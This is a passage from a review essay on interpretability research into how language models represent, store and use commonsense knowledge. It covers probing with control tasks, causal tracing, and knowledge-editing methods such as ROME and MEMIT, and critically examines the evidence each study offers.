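If researchers can read a judgement from activations, they can also compare it with what the model writes. *When Language Describes the Impossible* (Lee, 2026) made this comparison on a small scale, using logical contradictions such as a figure that is both a perfect square and a perfect circle. The model, Gemma 3 4B, was given 85 statements based on 17 philosophical cases and asked to label each as coherent, contradictory, paradoxical or underdetermined. It labelled 58 of them paradoxical. When the labels were reduced to coherent or not coherent, it classified 93% of the incoherent statements and 41% of the coherent ones correctly, an average of 67%.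 A probe of the model's activations reached 79% on the same measure, while classifiers given only the wording did little better than guessing.

The comparison gives the probe an advantage, because the probe was trained on the correct labels for most of the statements, while the model was given only a one-sentence definition of each category. Lee's probe shows that a classifier can learn to separate coherent from incoherent statements using information in the activations. Lee leaves open whether Gemma had already made that separation itself.

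Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, report a much larger gap. They asked models yes-or-no questions about cause and effect in short stories, some of which contradict common sense, for example by describing a world in which smoking prevents lung cancer. A probe trained only on stories that agree with common sense was tested on 80 that contradict it. It recovered the answer that the story supports at least 96.9% of the time in all eight models, which had 0.5 billion to 72 billion weights. The models' own answers were right only 35% to 52.5% of the time.

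Ding and Zhang conclude that the models encode the answer but fall back on common sense in their responses. The second claim doesn't fit the scores well, because a model that always followed common sense would get almost every one of these questions wrong, and these models got about half wrong. The correct answer was "yes" for 47.5% of the questions, so always answering "yes" would score 47.5% and always answering "no" would score 52.5%. Scores in this range may therefore reflect a tendency to give the same answer to every question.

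The probe's high accuracy may also come from a shortcut. Each training pair contained a question about whether one thing causes another and the same question with cause and effect swapped, so the probe might have learned something about the form of the question. Ding and Zhang acknowledge that their labels partly overlapped with question format, and they base their claim on stricter tests that separate direct causes from shared causes and mere correlation. On those tests, the probe for Qwen2.5 14B and the model's own yes-or-no answers were both right every time. The best-controlled items therefore show that the answer can be read from the activations, but they show no gap between what the probe reads and what the model answers.

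The question format may explain the model's wrong answers. When Ding and Zhang asked Qwen2.5 7B to choose between two arrows labelled A and B, one for each causal direction, it scored 98.8% on the stories that contradict common sense. This supports their main warning, that a wrong "yes" or "no" doesn't prove the model lacks the answer. It also shows that changing the format can sometimes get the right answer without a probe.

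The answer in these stories came from the prompt and contradicted the model's everyday knowledge. Researchers who read "smoking prevents cancer" in a model's activations therefore can't conclude that the model believes this about the real world.

### Has the probe learned the task by itself?

A probe is also trained, so its success may come more from its own training than from the language model. If a flexible enough probe can identify each word from the activations, it can memorise a label for every word and score well on a task the language model never learned.

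Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure this. They were reading parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from ELMo, an early language model. For comparison, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict those labels. "Dog" might get label 17 wherever it occurred. The language model can't have learned these labels, so any success on this control task must come from memorisation by the probe. They subtract one accuracy from the other:

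selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

This is not the same as the selectivity of an intervention.

A linear probe of the form given earlier scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the random labels. Adding a layer to the probe raised these scores to 97.3% and 92.8%. The more complex probe is slightly more accurate on parts of speech, but its selectivity, the gap between the two scores, is only 4.5 points, compared with 26 for the linear probe. Comparing selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse a conclusion about the language model. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second but lower selectivity, so the first layer's advantage may have come from making individual words easier to recognise.

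Control tasks remain in use, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents them as a baseline for probes. But they catch only one kind of shortcut. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the best way to solve a control task is simply to memorise each word's label and guess the most common label for new words. In real language, a word's label can depend on context, as with "love", which is a noun in some sentences and a verb in others.

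For common sense, the more worrying shortcut is a general rule that has little to do with plausibility. If the impossible sentences in a training set often contain abstract nouns such as "sigh", a probe could learn to detect abstract nouns and do well on hundreds of new sentences. Its low score on random labels would not reveal the problem. Ding and Zhang's control has this limitation. Their probe beat one trained on shuffled labels by 30 to 36 percentage points, but a probe that had learned the format of the question would also have passed this test.

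Sentences that break the suspected rule are a better test. Lepori and colleagues' vectors passed one such test when they favoured a traveller over a microscope, even though the topic suggested the microscope. These vectors are averages, which have much less capacity to memorise than a trained probe. The objection that a probe has learned the task by itself is therefore weaker against their result than against most others.

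### Does the model use what the probe reads?

A model may also not use the information a probe finds, as Levinstein and Herrmann objected. Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*. A probe might correctly read from the activations that the subject of "The cats run across the yard" is plural, but that doesn't show that the model chose "run" over "runs" for this reason. To find out, researchers have to change the activations.

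One way is to remove the information and see what the model can no longer do. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, trained a linear probe to read a property from BERT and then deleted the direction that the probe relied on. If w is that direction, scaled to length one, the deletion is

h ← h − (w · h) w.

In the two-activation example, deleting the direction (2, 1) changes the car's activations from (3, 2) to (−0.2, 0.4) and the cloud's from (1, 4) to (−1.4, 2.8). Both now score zero on the difference vector, but they still differ, so a new probe could tell them apart. Elazar and colleagues therefore trained another probe on what remained, deleted its direction too, and continued until no linear probe could do better than always predicting the most common label.

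Any deletion may damage a model, so the team compared each result with the effect of deleting the same number of random directions. The table shows how often BERT still predicted the right word.

| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Words right before deletion (%) | After deleting the property (%) | After deleting random directions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.3 | 94.1 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
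| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5 | 94.0 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| Grammatical relation between words | 76.0 | 94.1 | 7.1 | 12.3 |

The probe read all four properties far more accurately than chance. BERT clearly depended on parts of speech, and to a lesser extent on names. Deleting phrase boundaries did no harm, even though the probe had read them with 85% accuracy. To remove grammatical relations, the method had to delete 738 of 768 directions. Deleting that many at random also ruined the model, so the drop in the last row is only weak evidence that BERT depended on grammatical relations.

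The result for phrase boundaries applies only to the point just before the output, where Elazar and colleagues removed that information. BERT might have used it earlier. The task was also easy, because the input included the word BERT had to predict. When the team hid that word, accuracy fell from 57.7% to 56.9% after they removed phrase boundaries, and to 57.5% after they removed random directions instead, which suggests that BERT uses phrase boundaries very slightly. A removal test can therefore show that a model doesn't need some information at a given point, but not that the model never uses it.

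These properties are all grammatical, but newer work finds similar gaps for meaning. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) studied relations between a thing and the broader category it belongs to. These relations were readable in all four models tested, but changing them affected word predictions to very different degrees. In two Llama models, the relations were fairly easy both to read and to use for steering. In Qwen3 14B, they were often readable but had only weak control over the next word. A successful intervention on one model therefore doesn't show that the same intervention would work on another.

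A probe can also combine information the model uses with information it doesn't. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) studied a probe that predicts whether a statement is true from the activations of Gemma 2 9B. It split the probe into features using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into small parts. It then ranked the features by their importance to the probe and by how strongly the model's answers seemed to depend on them. The two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Disabling features that both the probe and the model relied on changed up to 27% of the answers, compared with 6% for features that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random ones. The probe therefore picked up some of the information the model used, but its accuracy was not enough to tell which part that was.

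Ding and Zhang's interventions also gave mixed results. They deleted the causal direction from one layer of Qwen2.5 7B and compared the model's predictions for 30 questions with its predictions for the reversed questions. The deletion shrank the difference between the two sets of predictions by 96%, while deleting a random direction had almost no effect, so the model seems to use the causal direction to tell the questions apart. But pushing the activations along that direction hardly changed the model's yes-or-no answers.

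Replacing a whole layer's activations at the last word with those from a similar story that agrees with common sense corrected 24 of 42 wrong answers. The replacement may have carried over many things besides causal direction, including the other story's answer. The deletion is the clearer result, though being able to distinguish two questions is not enough to answer them correctly.

### Readable from the start of training

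During training, information might become readable from a model's activations before it influences the output. Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, looked for such a delay in the Pythia models, whose developers have released copies saved at many stages of training. The study covers six model sizes, from 160 million to 12 billion weights, at eight stages from step 1,000 to step 143,000. It used four narrow tasks about choosing an answer, including one in which the model had to overcome a learned preference for a different answer.

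At each stage, Xun measured three things: how well a probe could read the correct answer from the activations, how well the model's output scores separated correct from incorrect answers, and whether pushing the activations along the probe's direction raised the correct answer's score. As a control, Xun pushed the activations by the same amount in random directions.

From step 1,000 onward, the probes scored at least 0.99 in every model, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The largest model's output rose gradually from 0.52 to 0.91 by the end of training. Pushing the activations along the probe's direction had no detectable effect in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training stage. It made the correct answer less likely in four, all within the first 2,000 steps, and more likely in one, the largest model at step 8,000. That improvement was gone by step 16,000. With 48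 comparisons, chance alone would produce about two results this far from zero.

These results are a clear reason not to assume that changing a readable direction will change the model's output. They are weaker evidence that representations "become readable before they become causal", as the paper's subtitle puts it, because in most of these models the representations had not become causal by the end of training. The largest model learned to answer fairly well, so it must have used some information about the correct answer. It may have stored that information in a different direction, or at a different layer, from the one the probe picked.

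The near-perfect early scores are also suspicious. A model at step 1,000 has learned very little, so the probe was probably detecting some simple difference in the prompts. The measurements were least sensitive in the two largest models, where random pushes typically moved the answer score by about 0.03. The largest effect of a push along the probe's direction, in any model, was 0.016. A repeat with two OLMo 2 models gave weaker evidence for the same conclusion. None of the four tasks tested judgements about what can happen in the world, so 43 out of 48 is not an estimate for plausibility judgements.

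### From a reading to evidence of use

If a probe or difference vector works on new sentences, and simpler factors such as word frequency and topic don't explain its success, then the activations distinguish the two kinds of event in a way that a simple calculation can recover. Lepori and colleagues have shown this convincingly for plausibility in several models of moderate size. Researchers can then use the vectors to look for likely mistakes, for example by checking every event that people call impossible but the vectors place among the possible ones. The labels still have to come from somewhere else, and a vector built from wrong labels could give confident readings of the wrong thing.

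To test whether the model uses the direction that separates cleaning a car from cleaning a cloud, researchers could delete that direction and ask the model which of the two a person could do. If the model relies on it, its judgement should get worse, and deleting a comparable random direction should do much less damage. Pushing the activations for the cloud sentence towards "possible" should make the model answer that a person could clean a cloud, and pushing those for the car sentence towards "impossible" should make it answer that a person couldn't clean a car. The pushes should keep the activations within the range that ordinary sentences produce, which the push in the Golden Gate Bridge experiment did not do.

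Khorasani and colleagues judge such interventions by completeness, which is how fully the intended property changes, and selectivity, which is how little unrelated properties change. After a successful intervention, the model should treat cleaning a cloud as possible whether it is answering a yes-or-no question, choosing between A and B, or continuing a story about someone with a ladder and a sponge. It should still know that clouds are in the sky and that "clean" is a verb. If the intervention only turned "no" into "yes", the researchers would probably have found a direction for that answer rather than for possibility.

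Even an experiment that met both standards would identify only the model's judgement, not the basis for it. A model might classify cleaning a cloud as implausible because it encodes that clouds are made of droplets and have no surface to wipe, or because "cloud" seldom appears as the object of "clean". Either basis could produce the same direction in the activations, with the same effect on the answer. To distinguish them, researchers have to examine earlier steps in the computation for what the model has stored about clouds.

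## Where is commonsense knowledge stored, and does editing it there prove the point?

Whatever a model knows before it reads a text must be stored in its weights, because activations exist only while it processes text. To find particular pieces of knowledge there, researchers trace which internal states an answer depends on, then change nearby weights to see whether the answer changes. Most of this work concerns encyclopedic facts. The few studies of common sense use the same methods, and two of them reach different conclusions about where the knowledge is stored.

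### MLP layers as memories

MLP layers hold about two-thirds of a typical transformer's weights, so they are an obvious place to look. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, treated each MLP layer as a long list of memories. Each memory has a key k_i, which determines when it responds, and a value v_i, which it then adds to the output. (Attention heads have keys and values too, but these are separate.) For an input x, the layer computes

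MLP(x) = Σ f(x · k_i) v_i,

where f turns negative numbers into zero. The better the input matches a key, the more of that memory's value enters the sum.

To find out what the keys respond to, Geva and colleagues picked 160 at random from a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles, with 4,096 memories per layer. They found the 25 training passages that activated each key most strongly and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one for every key. One key in the first layer responded to text ending in "substitutes", and one in the last layer responded to text about television shows. Keys in lower layers generally responded to wording and those in upper layers to topics. In the upper layers, a value's top-ranked word matched the next word in the passage that most activated its key up to 3.5% of the time, which is low but far above the 0.0004% expected by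 chance.

None of these memories amounts to a statement such as "clouds have no surface to wipe". A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the memories in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every memory in it. So even if this picture is right, one piece of knowledge probably involves many memories, each of which also serves other purposes. The students also saw only the passages that activated a key most strongly, which may not be typical of everything that activates it. Even so, *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still describes MLP layers as key-value memories.

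### Causal tracing

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced causal tracing, a method for finding which layers matter for a particular fact. It is a form of activation patching, which replaces some activations in one run of a model with those from another. Causal tracing runs the same prompt three times, for example "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should continue with "Seattle". The probabilities below are invented.

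1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally and the researchers save all its activations. "Seattle" gets a probability of 0.80.
2. In the damaged run, they add random noise to the tokens of "Space Needle" before the first layer. The probability of "Seattle" falls to 0.20.
3. In the restored run, they add the same noise but put back the saved activations at one layer and one word position, and let the model compute the rest. The probability rises to 0.55.

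The total effect is what the damage costs, and the indirect effect is how much of that one restored state brings back:

total effect = P(clean) − P(damaged) = 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60

indirect effect = P(restored) − P(damaged) = 0.55 − 0.20 = 0.35.

In this example, restoring a single state recovers more than half of the lost probability. Repeating the third run for every layer and position shows which states matter.

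Meng and colleagues averaged such maps over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights in 48 layers. The damage lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 points on average. As expected, restoring states near the end of the computation recovered much of that loss. Unexpectedly, restoring a single state in the middle layers at the last token of the subject (the "le" of "Needle") recovered up to 8.7 points. Restoring only the MLP outputs there recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring only the attention outputs recovered 1.6.

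They concluded that the middle MLP layers take in a representation of the subject and return facts about it, which attention later copies to the end of the prompt. The map supports this conclusion but doesn't establish it, because tracing restores activations and so shows where information about the Space Needle passes on its way to the answer. The team further inferred that the weights of those layers store the fact, and tested this by changing the weights.

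### ROME and MEMIT

Changing a small set of weights so that a model gives a new answer on one matter, and keeps its other answers, is known as knowledge editing. The method that Meng and colleagues built, ROME, edits one MLP layer. To move the Space Needle to Paris, it first averages the activations inside that layer over short texts ending in "Space Needle", which gives the key k\*. It then searches for a value v\* that makes the model answer "Paris" when it replaces the layer's output at that point. Finally it changes the layer's second weight matrix, W, so that the key produces the value:

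W_new = W + Λ (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − W k\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ k\*).

Multiplying W_new by k\* gives exactly v\*. The matrix C summarises which keys are common in ordinary text, and multiplying by its inverse reduces the edit's effect on them. The edit also shifts the output for any other key k, by Λ times (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk. It therefore affects inputs whose keys resemble the edited one, even if their meanings are different.

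ROME worked very well for encyclopedic facts. On CounterFact, a test set of false statements, the edited GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one for practically all the edited statements and for 96.4% of paraphrases. For similar subjects that the edit should have left alone, it gave the right answer the higher probability in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before editing and 40.4% after ordinary training on the new statement, restricted to one layer. The edits also carried over to new sentences, where the model added details of its own. After ROME changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, the model wrote that Curie had invented the first vaccine.

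MEMIT, the successor to ROME, spreads each change over several layers and can make thousands of edits at once. According to *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024), the main difference in their objectives is that ROME forces the new association to hold exactly, while MEMIT only keeps the error small. Both methods edit in one direction. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), which introduced MEMIT, notes that "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" and "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook" need separate edits. A person who learned one would know the other, so each edit adds something narrower than a belief about Tim Cook.

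### Tracing plausibility judgements

Meng and colleagues didn't examine other kinds of belief, such as spatial or logical ones. Gupta and colleagues applied their method to plausibility judgements, using two sets of short statements that a model must label true or false. PEP3k has 3,062 physical events, such as a man swallowing a paintball, and 20Q has 5,096 statements that people wrote while playing twenty questions.

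GPT-2 XL scored 51.3% on PEP3k and 51.9% on 20Q, where guessing gives about 50%, and tracing found no pattern. The team then fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on 1,225 labelled PEP3k statements. Its accuracy on other PEP3k statements rose to 77.1%, and tracing found a clear pattern.

Because plausibility depends on every part of a statement, researchers added noise to the subject, the verb and the object in turn. Late layers at the end of the statement mattered, as expected, but early MLP layers at the noised word did too. Their effects were largest at layer 5 for subjects and verbs and at layer 12 for objects. For encyclopedic facts, the corresponding site is in the middle layers.

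The blank map before fine-tuning doesn't show that the knowledge was scattered or missing. A model that is guessing gives much the same answer with or without noise, so restoring any state can recover little probability. GPT-2 XL may have encoded a good deal about what people can swallow without connecting it to the words "true" and "false".

For the same reason, the clear map after fine-tuning is hard to interpret. Fine-tuning may have connected older knowledge to the new task, in which case tracing found where the model uses that knowledge. Or it may have built a new procedure for labelling short statements, and tracing found that procedure. About 1,200 examples can't teach a model much about the physical world, so the fine-tuned model was probably drawing on what it already knew, but the states that tracing picked out could still belong to the new procedure. A test without fine-tuning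 would help to settle this. Researchers could take a minimal pair, such as a teacher buying a laptop and a laptop buying a teacher, and trace which states restore the difference in probability between them.

### Correcting the judgements

Gupta and colleagues next tried to correct the fine-tuned model's mistakes. They adapted MEMIT to edit at the subject, verb or object, and tried several groups of neighbouring layers. They chose the best settings on a small set of statements and applied them to 1,531 others. For comparison, they also tried more fine-tuning, either for a fixed time or stopping at the best score. The table shows the results for PEP3k, where the F1 score is almost the same as accuracy.

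| Method | F1 score | Wrong judgements corrected (%) | Right judgements spoiled (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 76.5 | – | – |
| Fine-tuning, best stopping point | 80.9 | 50.8 | 9.8 |
| Fine-tuning, fixed time | 56.9 | 98.9 | 55.3 |
| Editing at the subject | 84.7 | 77.2 | 13.0 |
| Editing at the verb | 91.9 | 88.3 | 7.0 |
| Editing at the object | 86.7 | 72.8 | 9.0 |

Editing at the verb beat the better version of fine-tuning by 11 points. On 20Q the best edit won by a similar margin, 88.1 to 77.4. These scores measure how well a method can make several hundred corrections without damaging the judgements around them. They don't mean that the edited model judges new events better, because each method received the right answers to the mistakes it was then scored on. Part of the gap comes from the choice of settings. On the small set used to choose them, fine-tuning scored 90.2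 and verb editing 95.1, so fine-tuning's score fell far more when the same settings were applied to new statements.

The team's selectivity test was more revealing. For PEP3k, it used 265 statements that two GPT-2 models had both misjudged, along with paraphrases, reasons ("soil is porous") and unrelated statements that an edit should not affect ("rocks absorb oil").

| Method | Statement corrected (%) | Unrelated judgements unchanged (%) | Paraphrases right (%) | Reasons accepted (%) |
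|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 0 | 100 | 33.6 | 31.1 |
| Fine-tuning, best stopping point | 39.6 | 77.1 | 39.9 | 55.7 |
| Fine-tuning, fixed time | 99.6 | 25.9 | 68.7 | 62.3 |
| Editing at the subject | 72.1 | 72.7 | 47.9 | 35.9 |
| Editing at the verb | 87.9 | 58.2 | 37.4 | 31.1 |
| Editing at the object | 75.5 | 58.0 | 44.0 | 34.7 |

Verb editing, which did best by a clear margin in the first table, corrected 88% of the statements but did not change how often the model accepted the reasons for them. The other two edits raised that rate by less than five points. On 20Q, the acceptance rate was 39.4% before editing and between 37.8% and 41.9% after it. So editing typically changes the model's verdict without adding the understanding that would support it. The edited model labels "soil absorbs oil" true but still labels "soil is porous" false.

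Fine-tuning did much better in the last column, but this may be misleading. Every reason is a true statement, so any method that makes the model output "true" more often will raise the score. Fixed-time fine-tuning also reversed three-quarters of the unrelated judgements, whereas random answers would reverse about half, and it brought no real gain in accepted reasons on 20Q. Before any correction, the model rejected more than two-thirds of the reasons. This may be because many of them are longer than the subject-verb-object statements it was fine-tuned on, and because they belong to statements that were hard for both models.

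Editing also changed many unrelated judgements. After verb edits, 42% of them flipped. The damage was smaller on 20Q, where between 13% and 21% flipped. Subject edits there changed 29% of judgements about the same subject with a different object, but only 13% of those about a different subject. Object edits showed the reverse pattern. This may be because GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so an edit made at "Soil" takes effect before the model processes "absorbs oil" and can affect any statement about soil that follows.

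The opposite problem arose with synonyms. After an edit at the verb, the model gave the right answer for 71% of statements with a synonym for the object ("Soil absorbs grease"), but for only 34% of those with a synonym for the verb ("Soil consumes oil"). Subject and object edits likewise failed on synonyms for the word they had targeted. A different word produces a different key, which doesn't retrieve the new value. The edits therefore seem to tie the model's answer to particular words, whereas a correction to common sense should apply to whatever the words describe.

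Gupta and colleagues also repeated the tracing on statements they had successfully corrected. The average indirect effect at the verb was 0.47 in the model edited there, compared with 0.20 in the fine-tuned one. They take this as further support for the link between tracing and editing, but it only checks that tracing can detect an edit in the place where it was made. Where the model stored its plausibility knowledge before the edit is still an open question.

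### Common sense in longer answers

*Commonsense Knowledge Editing Based on Free-Text in LLMs* (2024) concludes instead that commonsense knowledge is dispersed over many MLP and attention layers. Its test set, CKEBench, has 15,600 items made from ATOMIC. A typical prompt is "PersonX about to get married, as a result, PersonX wants to", and the target answer is "live happily ever after".

Causal tracing normally follows the probability of one word, but these answers average 16 tokens. The paper therefore lets the model write an answer in the restored run and has two other models, GPT-4 and Llama 3 8B, rate how similar it is to the target. A layer's contribution is the average of the two ratings:

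P = (S₁ + S₂) / 2.

The study traced 100 items for each of 23 kinds of relation and recorded the three highest-scoring layers each time. The top MLP layers were mostly in the front and middle of the network, while the top attention layers were scattered across most of it.

This score is much cruder than a probability. Someone about to get married might just as well want to book a band, but a restored state that produced this sensible answer would get a low rating. The ratings also depend on phrasing and on two models whose outputs may vary. Taking the top three layers for every item makes this worse, because it selects three even when the layers differ only by noise. Noisy scores would produce the same scattered pattern that the paper reports for attention.

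A second experiment, meant to confirm the result, compares the model's internal state before and after each layer, partly by converting both states into word predictions and counting how many of the top 50 words they share. The paper first says that a similarity near zero means the layer contributes most, but in its analysis it says this means the layer is "not very helpful for the final prediction".

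The result depends on which reading is correct. Similarity was near zero everywhere except the middle MLP layers for encyclopedic facts, and only in the front and middle MLP layers for common sense. If near zero means a large contribution, common sense is in the front and middle layers, as the paper concludes, but facts are everywhere except the middle, which contradicts the earlier work it accepts. If near zero means a small contribution, facts are in the middle layers, as expected, but common sense is in the later ones. Neither reading supports both of the paper's conclusions. A layer can also change the model's state a great deal for reasons unrelated to stored knowledge, such as working out the grammar.

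The paper's editing method changes both MLP and attention layers, which it selects separately for each item. On GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, the method scored 60.3 for producing the new answer, compared with 45.6 for MEMIT and 14.5 for the unedited model. Editing only the MLP layers still scored 58.5, while editing only the attention layers scored 18.8. Almost all of the improvement therefore came from the MLP layers, although the paper calls attention layers "crucial" for editing common sense.

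### Why the two studies disagree

The two studies gave their models different tasks. Labelling a short statement requires a single judgment, which may depend heavily on how early layers process one word. Writing out what a bride or groom wants also requires grammar, a choice of phrase and some sense of how stories go. A layer that helps with any of these can raise the similarity score, so the knowledge may look more dispersed than it is.

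The two studies also used different models and measures. Gupta and colleagues traced the probability of "true" or "false" in GPT-2 models, after fine-tuning that may have produced the pattern they found. The free-text study used newer models without such fine-tuning, but its score may have produced the scatter. Each result could therefore come largely from its method. The early-layer effects in the fine-tuned GPT-2 models are better measured, but they come from one task in two small models from 2019. To compare the claims directly, researchers would need to trace one model on one set of events, once with a choice between two labels and once with a written answer, and check whether the effects appear in the same places.

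### Does a successful edit show where the knowledge was?

If tracing points to a layer, and editing that layer changes the answer, it is tempting to conclude that the layer held the knowledge. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this reasoning on 652 facts that GPT-J knew. For each fact they used causal tracing to measure how much each layer mattered. They then edited the fact at different layers and measured how far the probability of the new answer rose, as a share of the largest possible rise:

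rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before).

Edits did not work best at the layers where tracing found the fact, although they should have if they worked by overwriting stored knowledge. At layer 6, the usual place for ROME edits in GPT-J, the correlation between the tracing result and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%. Many facts seemed to be at layers 16 to 20, yet edits at layer 6 changed them successfully.

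The result also held for how well edits carried over to paraphrases, for other editing methods and for attempts to erase a fact instead of replacing it. So it probably doesn't just reflect the lack of variation in ROME's scores, which were above 96% at every layer tested except the last. Tracing was most closely linked to editing success when the team made the editing task resemble tracing, by training the model to give the right answer despite noise in the subject. Even then, tracing explained only another 3% of the variation.

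Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute. This fits the design of a transformer, where each layer adds its output to a running total that all later layers take as input. It also fits how ROME works. ROME searches for whatever value makes the model output "Paris", so a successful edit shows that the layer can affect the answer, but the old fact may still be stored somewhere else.

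*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) provides an even clearer case, from a study of truthful answering in Alpaca 7B, a model with 1,024 attention heads. Probes picked out 16 heads that seemed to carry truthfulness, and pushing their activations along a simple direction improved truthfulness more than doing the same to random heads. But when Wang and Veitch used training to find the best possible edit for each set of heads, random sets did about as well as the chosen one, and nearly as well as training the whole model. They then tried 24 single heads chosen at random, and five were each enough on their own, though none of the five had stood out in the probing. Truthfulness is a general way of answering, so this result may not carry over to a single piece of knowledge, but it shows that a successful edit proves little unless it is compared with edits elsewhere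 in the model.

The commonsense results may show the same problem. In GPT-2 XL, tracing on PEP3k showed the largest effect for objects at layer 12, with only a small peak near the start, but the best object edits were at layers 3 to 5. Gupta and colleagues searched the layers that tracing suggested and, for objects, the first few, but not layers from the second half of the network for comparison, so nobody knows whether the same corrections would have worked there.

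Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mechanistic Unlearning* that location matters. They agree that causal tracing is a poor guide to editing, and found that editing the parts it identifies often works no better than updating the whole model. They attribute this to tracing's tendency to pick out the parts that turn a fact into an answer, so they looked instead for the MLP layers that retrieve the fact. For athletes and their sports, these were the layers where a probe became sharply better at reading the athlete's sport from the activations.

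They edited the sports of selected athletes in three models with 7 to 9 billion weights, fine-tuning only the layers being compared. Then they asked about the athletes in a multiple-choice format that the editing had not used. Models edited in the retrieval layers gave the new answer more than 40 percentage points more often than models edited elsewhere. In another test, they retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and asked about the other half. Up to 63% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge came back when causal tracing had guided the edit, compared with about 20% when the edit was in the retrieval layers. Probes also showed that models edited in the layers chosen by causal tracing still encoded the original sport almost perfectly in their early layers.

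These results are consistent with those of Hase and colleagues. An edit almost anywhere in the model can change the answer to the question it was designed for, but an edit at the right place also changes the answer when the question is rephrased and makes the old answer harder to recover. The useful evidence about where knowledge is stored therefore comes from testing what remains after an edit and comparing the result with edits made elsewhere.

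By that standard, nobody has yet shown where a model stores a piece of common sense. The edits to GPT-2 XL changed its judgement about soil and oil, but they often failed on paraphrases and on synonyms for the edited word, and they did not carry over to the reasons for the judgement. Researchers could correct one judgement in the layers that tracing suggests and, in a separate copy of the model, in layers far from them. They could then ask both copies to choose between soil and slate for mopping up a spill, or to describe what happens when a can of oil tips over in a garden. If only the first copy behaved as though soil absorbs oil, that would be real evidence about where the knowledge is stored.

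### Side effects and newer methods

Each edit disturbs the weights a little, and the disturbances add up. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) used MEMIT to make edits one after another in GPT-J, drawing on 2,000 CounterFact examples. The model's answers about neighbouring facts got steadily worse, and it lost some of the earlier edits, though only about a third as many as with ROME. Common sense is likely to be more vulnerable to this damage, because everyday statements share so many words and concepts. Soil, oil and absorbing, for example, come up in far more situations than the Space Needle does.

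Another difficulty is that correcting one statement should correct many related ones. *ConKE* (2024) tries to do this by editing in more general and more specific versions of each statement along with the original. For soil and oil, these might be "porous materials absorb liquids" and "potting compost absorbs cooking oil". This should help with the synonym problem, but it also makes mistakes more harmful, since an overly broad generalisation would spread through the model. *ConKE* relies on Vera to verify the knowledge automatically, so it could miss the exceptions that Vera ignores.

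*CaseEdit* (Reddy and Kuo, 2025) studies common sense that holds in one household. GPT-4o mini generated the 900 edits in its test set. In one, the owner of a butter knife keeps it in a toolbox and uses it to tighten screws. Reddy and Kuo applied 50 of these edits, one after another, to Llama 3.2 3B and tested the model with multiple-choice questions. The best method was AlphaEdit, which removes from each weight change any part that would alter the layer's output for a sample of existing keys. It scored 93% on the edited statements, 91% on rewordings, 90% on questions that depend on the new knowledge and 87% on unrelated objects. MEMIT scored three to five points lower on the first three measures and one point lower on the last.

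These scores look far better than those for GPT-2 XL, but the tests are too different to compare. The table in *CaseEdit* also gives the unedited model zero on all four measures. One of these measures is for leaving unrelated objects alone, on which an unedited model should score perfectly, so it is unclear what that measure records. It is also unclear how well AlphaEdit handles many edits. According to the abstract, it outperforms the other methods even then, but according to the results section, it holds up less well than they do. Reddy and Kuo show that the model's confidence in an edited answer gradually declines as the number of unrelated edits rises to 200, though not by enough to reverse the answer.

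The butter knife example also shows a flaw in applying these methods to common sense. An edit that moves the Space Needle to Paris should remove Seattle as its location, because a building can be in only one city, but a butter knife that tightens screws can still spread butter. *CaseEdit* presents the old and new uses as competing answers and counts only the new one as right, so a model can get full marks even if it no longer accepts the knife's normal use. A fairer test would check whether the edited model accepts both uses and still rejects using the knife to boil an egg.

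## How does a model use commonsense knowledge when it answers?

To answer an everyday question, a model has to use what its weights encode about the subject when it chooses the next word. Researchers can trace how that information reaches the choice by reading or changing the model's internal states along the way. *Tracing and Dissecting How LLMs Recall Factual Knowledge for Real World Questions* (Wang, Wan and colleagues, 2025) does this with three commonsense tests, using the question "Can Harry Potter book a flight on Asiana Airlines?" as its worked example.

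### Patching, knockouts and projection

Wang and colleagues run a model on two prompts that differ by a few words and lead to different answers, whereas causal tracing damages a prompt with random noise. In one pair, Kendall starts to speak and either shocks everyone or is softer than expected, and the model describes Kendall as "aggressive" or "quiet". The researchers then replace one attention head's output in the first run with its output from the second. If "aggressive" becomes less likely, the head helped produce it. The head's attention weights show which earlier words it copied from, and the researchers can repeat the search from those words, working back towards the question.

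For the word "fictional" in an answer about Harry Potter, the team measured a head's effect on this share:

share = p(fictional) / Σ p(w), summed over the model's ten likeliest next words.

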